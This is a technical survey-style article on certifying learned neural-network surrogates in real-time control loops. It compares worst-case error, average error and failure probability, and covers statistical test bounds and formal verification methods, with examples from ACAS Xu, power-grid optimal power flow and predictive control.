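# Certifying learned surrogate models for real-time control: worst-case and average-case criteria

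## Learned surrogates in control loops and the two ways to judge them

A learned surrogate is a fast model, usually a neural network, that engineers train to imitate a slower function and then run in its place inside a control system. The slower function, called the reference function, can be a physics simulator, an optimisation solver, a control law or a large table of precomputed values. Engineers can usually evaluate it at any input, so they can generate as much training data as computing time allows and measure the surrogate's exact error at any single input. They cannot check every input, because most inputs are continuous quantities such as distances, loads and temperatures, and in service the surrogate will receive values that nobody tested.

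Certifying a surrogate means making a claim about it that other people can rely on. A certificate consists of the claim, the set of inputs it covers (the input domain), and the assumptions and evidence behind it. Practitioners disagree about what the claim should be. Tests on data kept out of training give an average error, which is often around one per cent for a well-trained network. An aviation regulator or a grid operator has more reason to worry about the largest error, or about how often large errors will occur, and the average is not enough to determine either.

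### Where surrogates sit in a control loop

A control loop joins a controller to a physical system, called the plant. The controller reads the plant's state and issues a command, the plant responds, and the cycle repeats. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists control policies, models of the plant and estimators of its state among the uses of neural networks in such loops. A surrogate can fill any of these roles.

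The standard example of a surrogate for a decision rule is from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score for every advisory in every situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to the best action in each state. Seven variables describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The resulting table has 120 million grid points with five scores at each, and fills over 2 GB even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores from the seven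 variables. Its parameters take up 2.4 MB. The table is the reference function and the network is the surrogate. Later researchers have regularly applied formal proof to networks of this kind.

In one power grid application, the reference function is an optimiser. The optimal power flow problem asks for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking limits on voltages, lines and generators. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to map loads directly to a solution, on test grids of 57 to 793 buses (nodes).

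Model predictive control is a similar case. At each step the controller plans a sequence of future commands by optimisation, applies only the first, then plans again. For linear plants, engineers can solve the problem in advance for all states, which gives a control law made of flat pieces, one for each region of the input space. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of constraints. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) counted 162 regions in a random example with two input parameters and 30 linear inequality constraints, and fitted a small network to the whole map.

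A predictive controller also needs a model of the plant, which it evaluates at every step of every plan it considers. Bemporad's example is a pendulum with friction and a nonlinear spring. The reference function integrates the equations of motion over 0.1 seconds, while a network with ten hidden neurons predicts the new angle and angular velocity directly. The largest error found in the predicted angle was 0.081 radians, or 2.82% in relative terms. Such an error distorts the forecast from which the controller computes its command, so its effect is harder to trace than that of a wrong command sent straight to the motor.

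The remaining role is virtual sensing, which means estimating quantities where sensors cannot reach. Nuclear reactors are a common setting. *Virtual Sensing-Enabled Digital Twin Framework for Real-Time Monitoring of Nuclear Systems* (2024) describes surrogates that estimate flow velocity, pressure and temperature at points of the primary circuit that have no physical sensor. The models are usually neural operators, networks that map a whole input profile to a whole output field. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies a heat exchanger model that takes an inlet velocity, an inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall, and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points of a mesh. Errors in the estimated field carry over to the actions of any operator or controller that relies on it.

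### Deadlines and hardware

Most of these surrogates exist because a control loop has a deadline, and even an accurate command is of little use if it arrives after the plant's state has changed. Growing uncertainty in generation and demand pushes grid operators to solve optimal power flow repeatedly and closer to real time, and the conventional solver becomes the bottleneck. Giraud and colleagues found that networks that predict all the bus voltages at once ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the solver. Networks that predict only the generator settings, and leave the rest of the grid state to a power-flow calculation, ran 40 to 140 times faster. For flow fields, a detailed simulation takes hours and a surrogate takes milliseconds. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) links the demand for such speed to compact reactors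 that run with growing autonomy.

The original motive for using a neural network in ACAS Xu was to save memory, not time. Older avionics can hold perhaps 120 MB of such data, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The first network took 50 times as long as the table lookup. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system may face 30 intruding aircraft at once and must average over several possible states for each. It therefore has to complete hundreds of evaluations in the second between advisories, on much slower machines. Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, only one of which runs for any given state, and this reduced the time to 0.97 of the table's. Similar limits apply to virtual sensors. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) points out that most research on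 neural operators assumes data-centre processors, while many of the intended uses require small devices with strict limits on time, memory and power.

### Three numbers for one error

Let $f$ be the reference function, $\hat f$ the surrogate and $D$ the input domain. The error at an input $x$ is

$$e(x) = |f(x) - \hat f(x)|,$$

with a suitable norm in place of the absolute value if the output has several components. Let $P$ be the operating distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur in use. The average-case error is the expected value of $e$ under $P$, and a test on $n$ inputs drawn from $P$ estimates it:

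$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[e(x)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i).$$

The worst-case error is the largest error anywhere in the domain:

$$e_{\max} = \max_{x\in D} e(x).$$

Between these two lies a quantity that needs a tolerance $\tau$, the largest error that the rest of the system can put up with. The inputs at which the surrogate exceeds it form the basic failure set, and the failure probability is the weight that the operating distribution gives to that set:

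$$F_\tau = \{x \in D : e(x) > \tau\}, \qquad p = P(F_\tau).$$

The worst-case error does not depend on $P$, which is an advantage when nobody knows the operating distribution. In practice, $P$ is often a modelling choice. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, and later Giraud's team both let loads vary between 60% and 100% of a reference level. Venzke's team sampled that range evenly, varying each load independently, whereas Giraud's drew correlated loads from a skewed distribution. The same surrogate has a different average error under each distribution but the same worst-case error. The drawback of ignoring $P$ is that an input that will never occur counts as much as one that occurs every minute, so an engineer who draws the domain too wide may reject a serviceable surrogate.

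The average error limits the failure probability. By Markov's inequality, $p \le \mathbb{E}[e]/\tau$, so large errors must be rare if the mean is small. But the average does not limit how large a rare error can be. Bemporad likewise notes that a small mean squared error, the usual training target, does not imply a small worst-case error.

### A narrow spike

Take a surrogate with one input, spread uniformly over $[0,1]$. Its error is 0.01 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it is 5. The mean error is

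$$0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 5 \approx 0.0105,$$

and the worst case is about 476 times as large. With a tolerance of 1, the failure set is the short interval and the failure probability is 0.0001.

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 points uniformly at random. Each point misses the interval with probability 0.9999, so all of them miss it with probability $0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.37$. In that case, the measured mean and maximum errors are both 0.01, so the results give no sign of a problem. If one point lands in the interval, the maximum rises to 5, but the mean rises only to 0.0105, a change few readers would notice. The root-mean-square error rises from 0.01 to about 0.05, so it reveals the problem more clearly than the mean does, but only if a point lands in the interval.

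A control loop that runs at 10 Hz calls the surrogate 36,000 times an hour. If the inputs were independent and uniform, they would land in the failure interval 3.6 times an hour on average. A test with more than a one-in-three chance of finding no failures could have cleared this surrogate.

Three neurons are enough to build such a spike, and ordinary training sets no limit on the slope. Real networks may still be smoother than this. A spike of height 5 on so narrow a base needs slopes of at least 100,000, so an engineer can rule it out by proving a much lower limit on how fast both functions change.

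Trained networks show the pattern in milder forms. Venzke and colleagues trained networks for a simplified, linear version of optimal power flow on seven test grids of up to 300 buses. The mean absolute error on test data was below 1% of the generators' range in every grid. They then computed the exact largest violation of the generator and line limits over the whole domain, which was on average 6.7 times the worst violation among all 100,000 training and test samples. For line limits on the 118-bus grid, the largest overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, while the true maximum was 510.8 MW, 32.7 times as much. The computation was exact, so the gap does not come from a cautious estimate. Roy and colleagues found a wider gap in relative terms. Their heat-exchanger surrogates had errors of about 1.5% in validation, but the error reaches 37% to 63%, depending on the network design, for some inputs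 within the physical bounds. They searched for such inputs on the assumption that an attacker could tamper with the sensor data, so their result shows that the failures exist but gives little information about how often they would occur in ordinary operation.

### Why a loop does not draw its inputs at random

The figure of 3.6 hits an hour assumed that each input was drawn independently, but in a control loop the network's output helps determine its next input, as Everett stresses. In ACAS Xu this link is explicit, because the previous advisory is one of the seven inputs and, in the version with 45 networks, helps select which network runs next. Even without such a link, a plant with any inertia will be in nearly the same state a tenth of a second later.

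Suppose the input in the spike example drifts by 0.00001 per call. Once it enters the bad interval, it stays there for ten calls, which produces one second of bad commands. The long-run share of bad calls may still be one in 10,000, but they arrive in bursts of ten, roughly one burst every 2.8 hours. Many plants would tolerate a single bad command lasting a tenth of a second but not ten in a row. With a drift of 0.001 per call, the input skips the interval in nine passes out of ten. If the controller holds the plant at a set point inside the interval, every call fails, but with a set point elsewhere the loop might run for years without a failure. The failure probability under a uniform distribution is the same in all these cases, so it cannot predict which of them will occur.

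The surrogate also changes the distribution of its own inputs. Engineers often collect test data while the slow reference controller is running, so the data describe the states that controller steers the plant into. A surrogate with a slight bias will steer the plant into different states, perhaps ones missing from the test set.

### Error against the reference, and harm

All the formulas so far compare the surrogate with the function it replaces. Safety requirements instead concern physical quantities, such as the distance between two aircraft or the current in a line. For ACAS Xu, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) defines failure as an intruder within 500 feet of the aircraft, without reference to the score table. Engineers can define failure sets by such requirements as well as by error.

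The two measures can move in opposite directions. The single large ACAS Xu network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of the grid states, more than two million in all. Yet when Julian and colleagues ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision fell from 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table to 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network. They attribute this to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points, where the table uses the score of the nearest point. Some of the network's departures from the table were therefore improvements. However, the first array of 45 small networks, compared with an updated table in 10 million encounters, raised the probability by about a quarter, from 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.846 × 10⁻⁴. Further changes to the training brought it down to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. If every encounter carried equal weight, that would be about 21 fewer near-collisions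 than the table's 1,472, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. The table itself lets some aircraft come too close, so a surrogate that reproduced it without error would do the same.

On the 57-bus grid of Venzke and colleagues, the surrogate's predicted generator settings differ from the optimal ones by 18.6% of a generator's range at the worst input. No input in the domain can lead to an overloaded line, but the surrogate can exceed generator limits by up to 23.7 MW. Whether this surrogate counts as good depends on which of these quantities the certificate covers.

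Small errors can do harm too. The cheapest operating point of a grid is often right on a limit, where any error in the wrong direction violates it. But if engineers design the rest of the system to withstand a disturbance in the command as large as the tolerance $\tau$, a worst-case error below $\tau$ is some evidence of safety. For predictive controllers, Bemporad suggests starting from a design that tolerates a given disturbance, then checking that the surrogate's largest error is no larger than that disturbance.

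Engineers who agree that a low average error is not enough still disagree about what else to require. Those who take the statistical view want a bound on the failure probability, computed from tests on inputs drawn as they will occur in use. Those who take the proof view want a mathematical proof that no input in the domain breaks a stated limit. Supporters of the testing view rely on a determined search for failures, which can be applied to whole systems too complicated for a proof. Supporters of the run-time view hold that nothing established in advance is sufficient, so a monitor has to check the surrogate while it operates and hand control to a fallback when a check fails.

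## The statistical view: bound how often the surrogate fails

Engineers who take the statistical view run the surrogate on randomly drawn inputs, record whether each run passes or fails, and use the counts to compute an upper limit on the failure probability. They need no access to the network's internals, and the calculation does not depend on its size or number of inputs, so the same test works for ten neurons or a hundred million parameters. They can test a simulator, the compiled code on its target processor or the real plant. A test on real hardware also covers delays, rounding errors and sensor noise, which a mathematical model of the network may leave out.

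For many plants, there are few alternatives to a statistical bound. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019) point out in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* that deciding whether a controller keeps every possible trajectory within its limits is in general intractable when the plant is nonlinear and uncertain. Bounding the share of trajectories that violate those limits requires only a simulator that engineers can run many times.

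### Tests that find no failure

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the operating distribution, and the surrogate fails with probability $p$. All $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this number is no larger than some small $\delta$, a surrogate that fails with probability $p$ or more had at most a $\delta$ chance of getting through. A tester who sees no failures can then claim, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the failure probability is below $p$. Solving $(1-p)^n = \delta$ gives the size of the test:

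$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

At 95% confidence the logarithm on the right is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ runs. For $p = 0.05$ the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For $p = 0.001$ it gives 2,995. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of runs by only 4.6, whereas certifying a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many.

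Nuclear safety engineers have long used the 59-run test, which they call the 95/95 rule. It is based on a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. To estimate how hot the fuel cladding could get in an accident, analysts draw the uncertain inputs of a simulation code at random, run the code 59 times and take the highest temperature. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below that value. Analysts who prefer the second-highest result, which depends less on a single odd run, need 93 runs. Neither version limits how high the temperature could go in the remaining 5% of runs, and a deliberate search can find runs well above the 95/95 limit.

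In the spike example, 10,000 uniform tests may well all pass. If they do, the formula supports the claim that the failure probability is below 0.0003, which is correct because the true value is 0.0001. But the test establishes little, because at 36,000 calls an hour a failure probability of 0.0003 would allow almost 11 bad commands an hour.

### Tests that find some failures

If $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which a result this good would have had only a $\delta$ chance of occurring:

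$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

With $k=0$ this reduces to the previous formula. The bound involves no approximation, but it assumes that the draws are independent and come from one distribution, that each test either passes or fails, and that the number of tests is fixed in advance.

Hoeffding's inequality also needs independent draws but applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a run that a plant spends within its limits. The true mean $\mu$ falls short of the mean $\hat\mu$ measured over $n$ runs by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This bound is loose for rare failures because it does not depend on the variance of the scores, which is small when nearly every test passes. Showing $p \le 0.001$ at 95% confidence from a test without failures takes about 1.5 million runs with Hoeffding's inequality, instead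 of 2,995.

Neither bound holds if the tester keeps adding runs until the result looks good, or retrains the network and tests it again on the same data. Each new attempt gives a bad surrogate another chance to pass. Karg and colleagues deal with this for a fixed list of $M$ candidate controllers, all tested on the same $N$ simulated scenarios. For each candidate, the engineer may discard the $r-1$ worst runs and take the largest remaining violation as its limit. All $M$ limits then hold together, with failure probability at most $p$ and confidence $1-\delta$, if

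$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i} \le \frac{\delta}{M}.$$

With ten candidates and no discarded runs, the 95/95 rule requires 104 runs instead of 59. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, $M$, so engineers can compare many settings on one batch of simulations.

### Data that also set the design

In the scenario approach, the engineer uses the samples to help choose the design. The engineer solves an optimisation problem whose constraint must hold in all $N$ sampled conditions, then bounds the probability that a new condition will violate it. If the problem is convex and has $d$ decision variables, the last formula applies with $M=1$ and $r=d$. At the 95/95 level, one variable requires 59 samples and ten require 311. Karg and colleagues regard this growth with dimension as the method's main limitation. Training a neural network is a non-convex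 problem with thousands of variables, so for surrogates the approach suits small adjustments after training, such as choosing one safety margin.

Conformal prediction sets such a margin from measured errors. The engineer runs the trained surrogate on $n$ fresh inputs, sorts the errors and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the margin. The error on the next input will be within this margin with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the $n$ inputs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For 95% coverage, 19 samples are enough, with the largest error as the margin.

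The 95/95 rule needs 59 samples because its guarantee is stronger. Conformal coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, and $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$, so about 38% of sets of 19 samples give a margin that covers less than 95% of future inputs. An operator with one surrogate and one calibration set cannot tell whether that set is among the 38%. Estimated reference values add further uncertainty. In *RRISE* (2026), a network replaces a slow randomised test of a classifier's robustness. The calibration values have a Clopper–Pearson error probability and the margin has a conformal one, and the probability that the guarantee fails is at most their sum.

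Exchangeability breaks down when an optimiser picks the inputs. An optimiser searching a surrogate for the best feasible decision tends to land where the surrogate is too optimistic, so errors at the chosen decisions can be larger than errors at random ones. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) therefore counts violations at the decisions the optimiser returns. On two process-optimisation benchmarks, the method certified a margin for a 12% violation limit if at most 19 of 300 new problems ended in a violation. For a single claim at 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound would have allowed 26. The method's threshold is stricter because it divides the 5% error probability among 40 claims. On 200 further problems per margin, no certified margin had a violation rate above 12%, while the eight rejected margins that went through the same check had rates of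 13% to 20%.

### A braking-distance surrogate

Airbus researchers have applied these ideas to estimating an aircraft's braking distance. The engineers' reference model is too computationally demanding to run on board. An under-estimate could send an aircraft off the end of a runway, while an over-estimate only makes the system less useful. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) therefore defines a surrogate as safe if it over-estimates the reference model's output with high probability.

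Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, reports results from 544,000 training samples, 181,000 calibration samples and 181,000 test samples. A network trained in the usual way had a mean squared error of 5.3 but under-estimated the distance 55% of the time. This is expected, because ordinary training penalises over-estimates and under-estimates equally. To correct it, the team found the largest under-estimate in the calibration set and added that amount to every prediction. The same data then determine both the shift and the error rate, so the team used a version of Bernstein's inequality that they proved for all possible shifts at once. Bernstein's inequality is related to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account.

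The shifted surrogate under-estimates with probability at most $4\times10^{-4}$, unless the calibration data were misleading, which has a one-in-a-billion chance. The rate measured on the test set was at most $10^{-5}$, or no more than one under-estimate in 181,000. The shift reduced accuracy considerably. The mean squared error rose to 94 for a network trained to anticipate the shift, and to between 112 and 142 for the others.

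The team's data would support a tighter bound. Choosing the smallest shift that covers every calibration sample is a scenario problem with one variable, so the zero-failure formula applies unchanged. For $n = 181{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the bound is about $1.15\times10^{-4}$, less than a third of the published figure.

The meaning of either number in service depends on how the team drew the inputs. Ducoffe notes that the distribution can come from real data or be uniform over a chosen domain, and that certification authorities require a domain wider than actual operations. Widening the domain to add only easy cases lowers the failure probability even though the surrogate has not changed, but it cannot lower the worst-case error. Gauffriau, Ducoffe and Malgouyres (2021) construct a network that over-estimates the reference function everywhere in the domain, so the input distribution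 no longer matters. Their method assumes that the reference function is monotone (for example, that a higher speed always means a longer braking distance), while the statistical bound needs no assumption about the reference function or the surrogate.

### Whole trajectories as samples

Every bound so far requires independent or at least exchangeable inputs, and consecutive calls in a control loop are neither. If the input in the spike example starts at a random point and drifts by 0.00001 per call, an hour of operation produces 36,000 calls but covers only 36% of the input range. A tester who treated these calls as independent and saw no failure would claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.000083. The true probability is 0.0001, and the tester has about a 64% chance of making this false claim.

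Supporters of the statistical view reply that a sample can be a complete run of the closed loop instead of a single call to the surrogate. The calls within a run can then depend on one another in any way, and only the runs have to be independent. This also answers the objection that a surrogate steers the plant into states missing from its test data, because the surrogate drives the plant in every run.

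Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to a simulated chemical reactor in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They designed a predictive controller that provably tolerates errors of up to 0.0051 in its command, the kind of design Bemporad recommends, and then trained a small network on 1.6 million of its decisions. To validate the network, they started the reactor from random states and let the network control it until the state reached a region where a simpler controller is known to be safe. A trajectory passed if the network's command stayed within 0.0051 of the original controller's at every state. Since a trajectory can fail this test and still be safe, the pass rate underestimates the share of safe trajectories.

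Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true pass rate is at most 0.87 percentage points lower, with 99% confidence. This gave the team the guarantee it wanted, that at least 99% of starting states lead to stable operation within the limits. The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer, and the finished network ran more than 200 times faster than the optimiser.

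Clopper–Pearson would have required far fewer trajectories. For the original 99% target, 459 trajectories without a failure would have been enough, or 662 with one. For the roughly 45 failed trajectories implied by the pass rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure probability is below 0.2% instead of 1%. The validation procedure also allows engineers to add trajectories until the test succeeds, which the inequality does not strictly permit. This makes no practical difference here, because the Clopper–Pearson bound on these data stays below 0.3% even with $\delta$ reduced from 1% to one in a million.

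In the reactor study only the starting state was random. Karg and colleagues also randomly draw the initial error in the state estimate, the measurement noise and every disturbance during the run. They measure both whether the trajectory violates a constraint and how large the worst violation is. They demonstrate the method on a towing-kite controller that runs on a low-cost microcontroller. The guarantee covers a fixed number of time steps, so it does not extend to longer operation unless something else guarantees safety from the last step onwards, as in the reactor study.

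Engineers also need to choose the score carefully, because an average score can overstate how often trajectories meet every requirement. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality to a weighted sum of a stability result and a constraint result. With the default equal weights, a stable trajectory that breaks a constraint still scores one half. If 2% of trajectories did this and the other 98% met both requirements, the average score would be 99%.

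### Criteria between the average and the worst case

An average-case certificate is enough when the requirement is itself an average. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami (2022) estimated the expected deviation of the water level in a pumped tank from its set value. They trained a surrogate on 1,000 simulations and used about 4,471 more to certify that its expected relative error was about 1.1%. They used this figure to bound the error in their estimate, and the whole process took 32 minutes instead of about six hours. The certificate does not bound the surrogate's error in any single scenario.

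A safety requirement usually does need some control over single cases. Value at risk, a measure that banks use for large losses, gives a threshold that bad outcomes exceed only with a chosen small probability. If $V$ is the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, negative when the limit holds, then the value at risk at level $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(V) = \inf\{a : P(V \le a) \ge 1-q\}.$$

A value of zero or less means that a violation has probability at most $q$. As $q$ falls, the measure approaches the worst case, ignoring outcomes of probability zero. For the error in the spike example, the measure is 0.01 when $q$ is at least 0.0001 and 5 when $q$ is smaller, so setting $q$ to 0.001 misses the spike. The measure also doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

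Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints*, use value at risk to check a planned trajectory before a controller carries it out. For every constraint at every time step they compute the value at risk over the plant's uncertain parameters, then take the largest result as the safety margin. The criterion is thus a worst case over times and constraints but a probabilistic one over the parameters. To estimate the margin from $M$ samples for $N$ constraints and $T$ time steps, with confidence $1-\delta$, their bound requires

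$$M \ge \frac{1}{2q^2}\ln\frac{2NT}{\delta}.$$

Their example is a crystallisation process with two quality limits and 301 time steps. At a risk level of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 505 samples. They used 200, so they present the resulting curves as indicators of risk, not as a certificate. Even with enough samples, the guarantee would apply to each quality limit at each time step separately. Adding up these 602 risks of 10% gives no useful bound on the chance of a violation somewhere along the trajectory.

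The surrogate makes the check fast enough to run online. Simulating the process directly took 7.2 seconds, compared with 0.034 milliseconds for a polynomial surrogate. But the statistical certificate then depends on a worst-case limit on the surrogate's error, which must hold for practically every parameter value and which the engineer adds to the margin. Santra and colleagues suggest that for some surrogates a separate validation set could provide this limit, but a finite sample shows only the largest error among the sampled points. A firm limit requires a proof or a further assumption about how smoothly the error varies.

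### When operating conditions change

Sampling whole trajectories accounts for the change in inputs that the surrogate itself causes, but not for changes that occur when the plant ages, the weather differs from past records or operators use the system in new ways. If no set of inputs becomes more than $c$ times as likely, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of $c$. For the braking-distance surrogate with $c=10$, the bound of $4\times10^{-4}$ would become $4\times10^{-3}$, which may still be acceptable. But if a controller holds the plant at a set point inside the failure interval of the spike example, $c$ is at least 10,000 and the bound becomes useless.

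One response is to renew the certificate during operation. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a controller's safety margin as the risk changes. It uses e-values, statistics that remain valid however often an engineer checks the data, so stopping at a good result does not invalidate them. In the experiments, false certificates occurred in at most 2.5% of cases. The method requires a limit, set in advance, on how fast the risk can rise. Smaller limits improved performance, but the guarantee no longer applies if the true risk rises faster than the limit. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the distribution with one about its rate of change, which engineers may find easier to defend for a slowly wearing pump than for a sudden sensor fault. One experiment also allowed a risk of up to 30%, far above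 what a safety-critical system could accept.

### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation the target for catastrophic failures is on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, a figure that Claviere (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, applies to systems under neural-network control. Suppose that a surrogate runs at 10 Hz, that every bad output is catastrophic and that failures are independent. The permitted failure probability per call is then

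$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8\times10^{-14},$$

and the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence gives $n \approx 3/p \approx 1.1\times10^{14}$ tests without a single failure. If each test required one solution from the reference optimiser in the reactor study, which took 0.71 seconds, a single processor would need 2.4 million years. Many plants would survive one bad command, which relaxes the requirement on each call, but the tester must then sample whole trajectories to find out how often bad commands come in a row. The target of $10^{-9}$ an hour still requires about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft in constant flight would take 34 years to accumulate them, and any change to the software would restart the count.

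This argument is older than learned surrogates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because doing so would take an impractical amount of testing. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate of software under repair do not avoid this problem. Redundancy does not avoid it either. Several separately written programs that vote on each output reach very low failure rates only if they fail independently, and checking that independence would again take an impossible number of tests. Networks trained on the same reference function are probably even less likely to fail independently, since they may all be inaccurate where the training data are thin.

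The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. If engineers begin with no firm opinion about a system's failure rate, $t$ hours without a failure give them only about an even chance that the next $t$ hours will also be failure-free. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore weak evidence about the next million. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

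A surrogate is in one way easier to test than the software these researchers had in mind, because the reference function gives the correct answer for any input. If the reference function is a table and one comparison takes a microsecond, $10^{14}$ tests take about three years on one processor and a day or two on a thousand. The obstacle is then that the test inputs must follow the operating distribution, which nobody knows to thirteen decimal places for an aircraft or a power grid. A set of inputs with probability $10^{-13}$ in operation can have probability zero in the tester's random generator. If the surrogate fails on that set, the test will pass even though the true failure rate is several times the target. Tests on the real plant would avoid this problem, but they take too long at these failure rates.

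The statistical view is easier to defend for less extreme targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that ignoring the cases where it works means missing chances to reduce risk. Establishing a limit of one failure in 1,000 missions takes about 3,000 independent simulated missions, which is a routine amount of computing for many plants. The bounds reported for the reactor (1% of starting states) and the braking-distance surrogate (0.04% of inputs) are similarly modest.

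## The proof view: show that no input makes the network break a limit

Engineers who take the proof view treat a trained network as a formula. Its weights are fixed, and it contains only sums, products and one simple nonlinear function repeated many times, so a program can analyze every input in the domain at once. The engineers want to prove that for every input $x$ in the domain $D$, a quantity $g(x)$ computed from the network's output stays at or below a limit $c$. In a grid surrogate, $g$ could be the power by which a generator exceeds its rating, with $c$ equal to zero.

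Such a theorem would remove the obstacle that keeps statistical tests far from establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If no input in the domain $D$ breaks the limit, the failure probability is zero under every distribution on $D$, so nobody has to know the operating distribution. As long as the inputs stay in $D$, the theorem holds even if successive inputs depend on one another, the controller holds the plant at one set point for a year, the surrogate steers the plant into states missing from the test data, or an attacker chooses the inputs. It also rules out narrow spikes above the limit, like the one that 10,000 random tests miss more than a third of the time.

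Supporters of proof also argue that a search for failures may find none because the search was too weak. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that researchers have often declared a defence for image classifiers successful after testing it against the known attacks, only for a new kind of attack to defeat it later.

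### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a domain and a limit, and usually searches for an input that breaks the limit. It can report a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false claim. A complete verifier, given enough time, always reports either a proof or a counterexample.

Certification depends on soundness because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous surrogate. A sound but incomplete verifier at worst fails to approve a good one. Incomplete verifiers reason about a set that contains every output the network can produce, and usually some it cannot. If the whole set respects the limit, so does the network, but if part of the set breaks the limit, the verifier cannot determine whether the network ever produces those outputs. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit also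 leaves some cases undecided, but its users can resolve more of them by letting it run longer.

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear function. In most of the networks that engineers verify, this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once every neuron's state is known, the network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to find. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

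A network with two neurons is small enough to follow by hand:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so its largest value is 1. Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The network meets this requirement, but the methods below differ in whether and how they can prove it.

### Exact encoding with integers

The first method turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industrial solvers for such problems have existed for decades. Suppose that a neuron's input $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and call its output $h$. A variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1 records the neuron's state:

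$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h = z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and the solver can maximise any linear function of the network's outputs over the domain.

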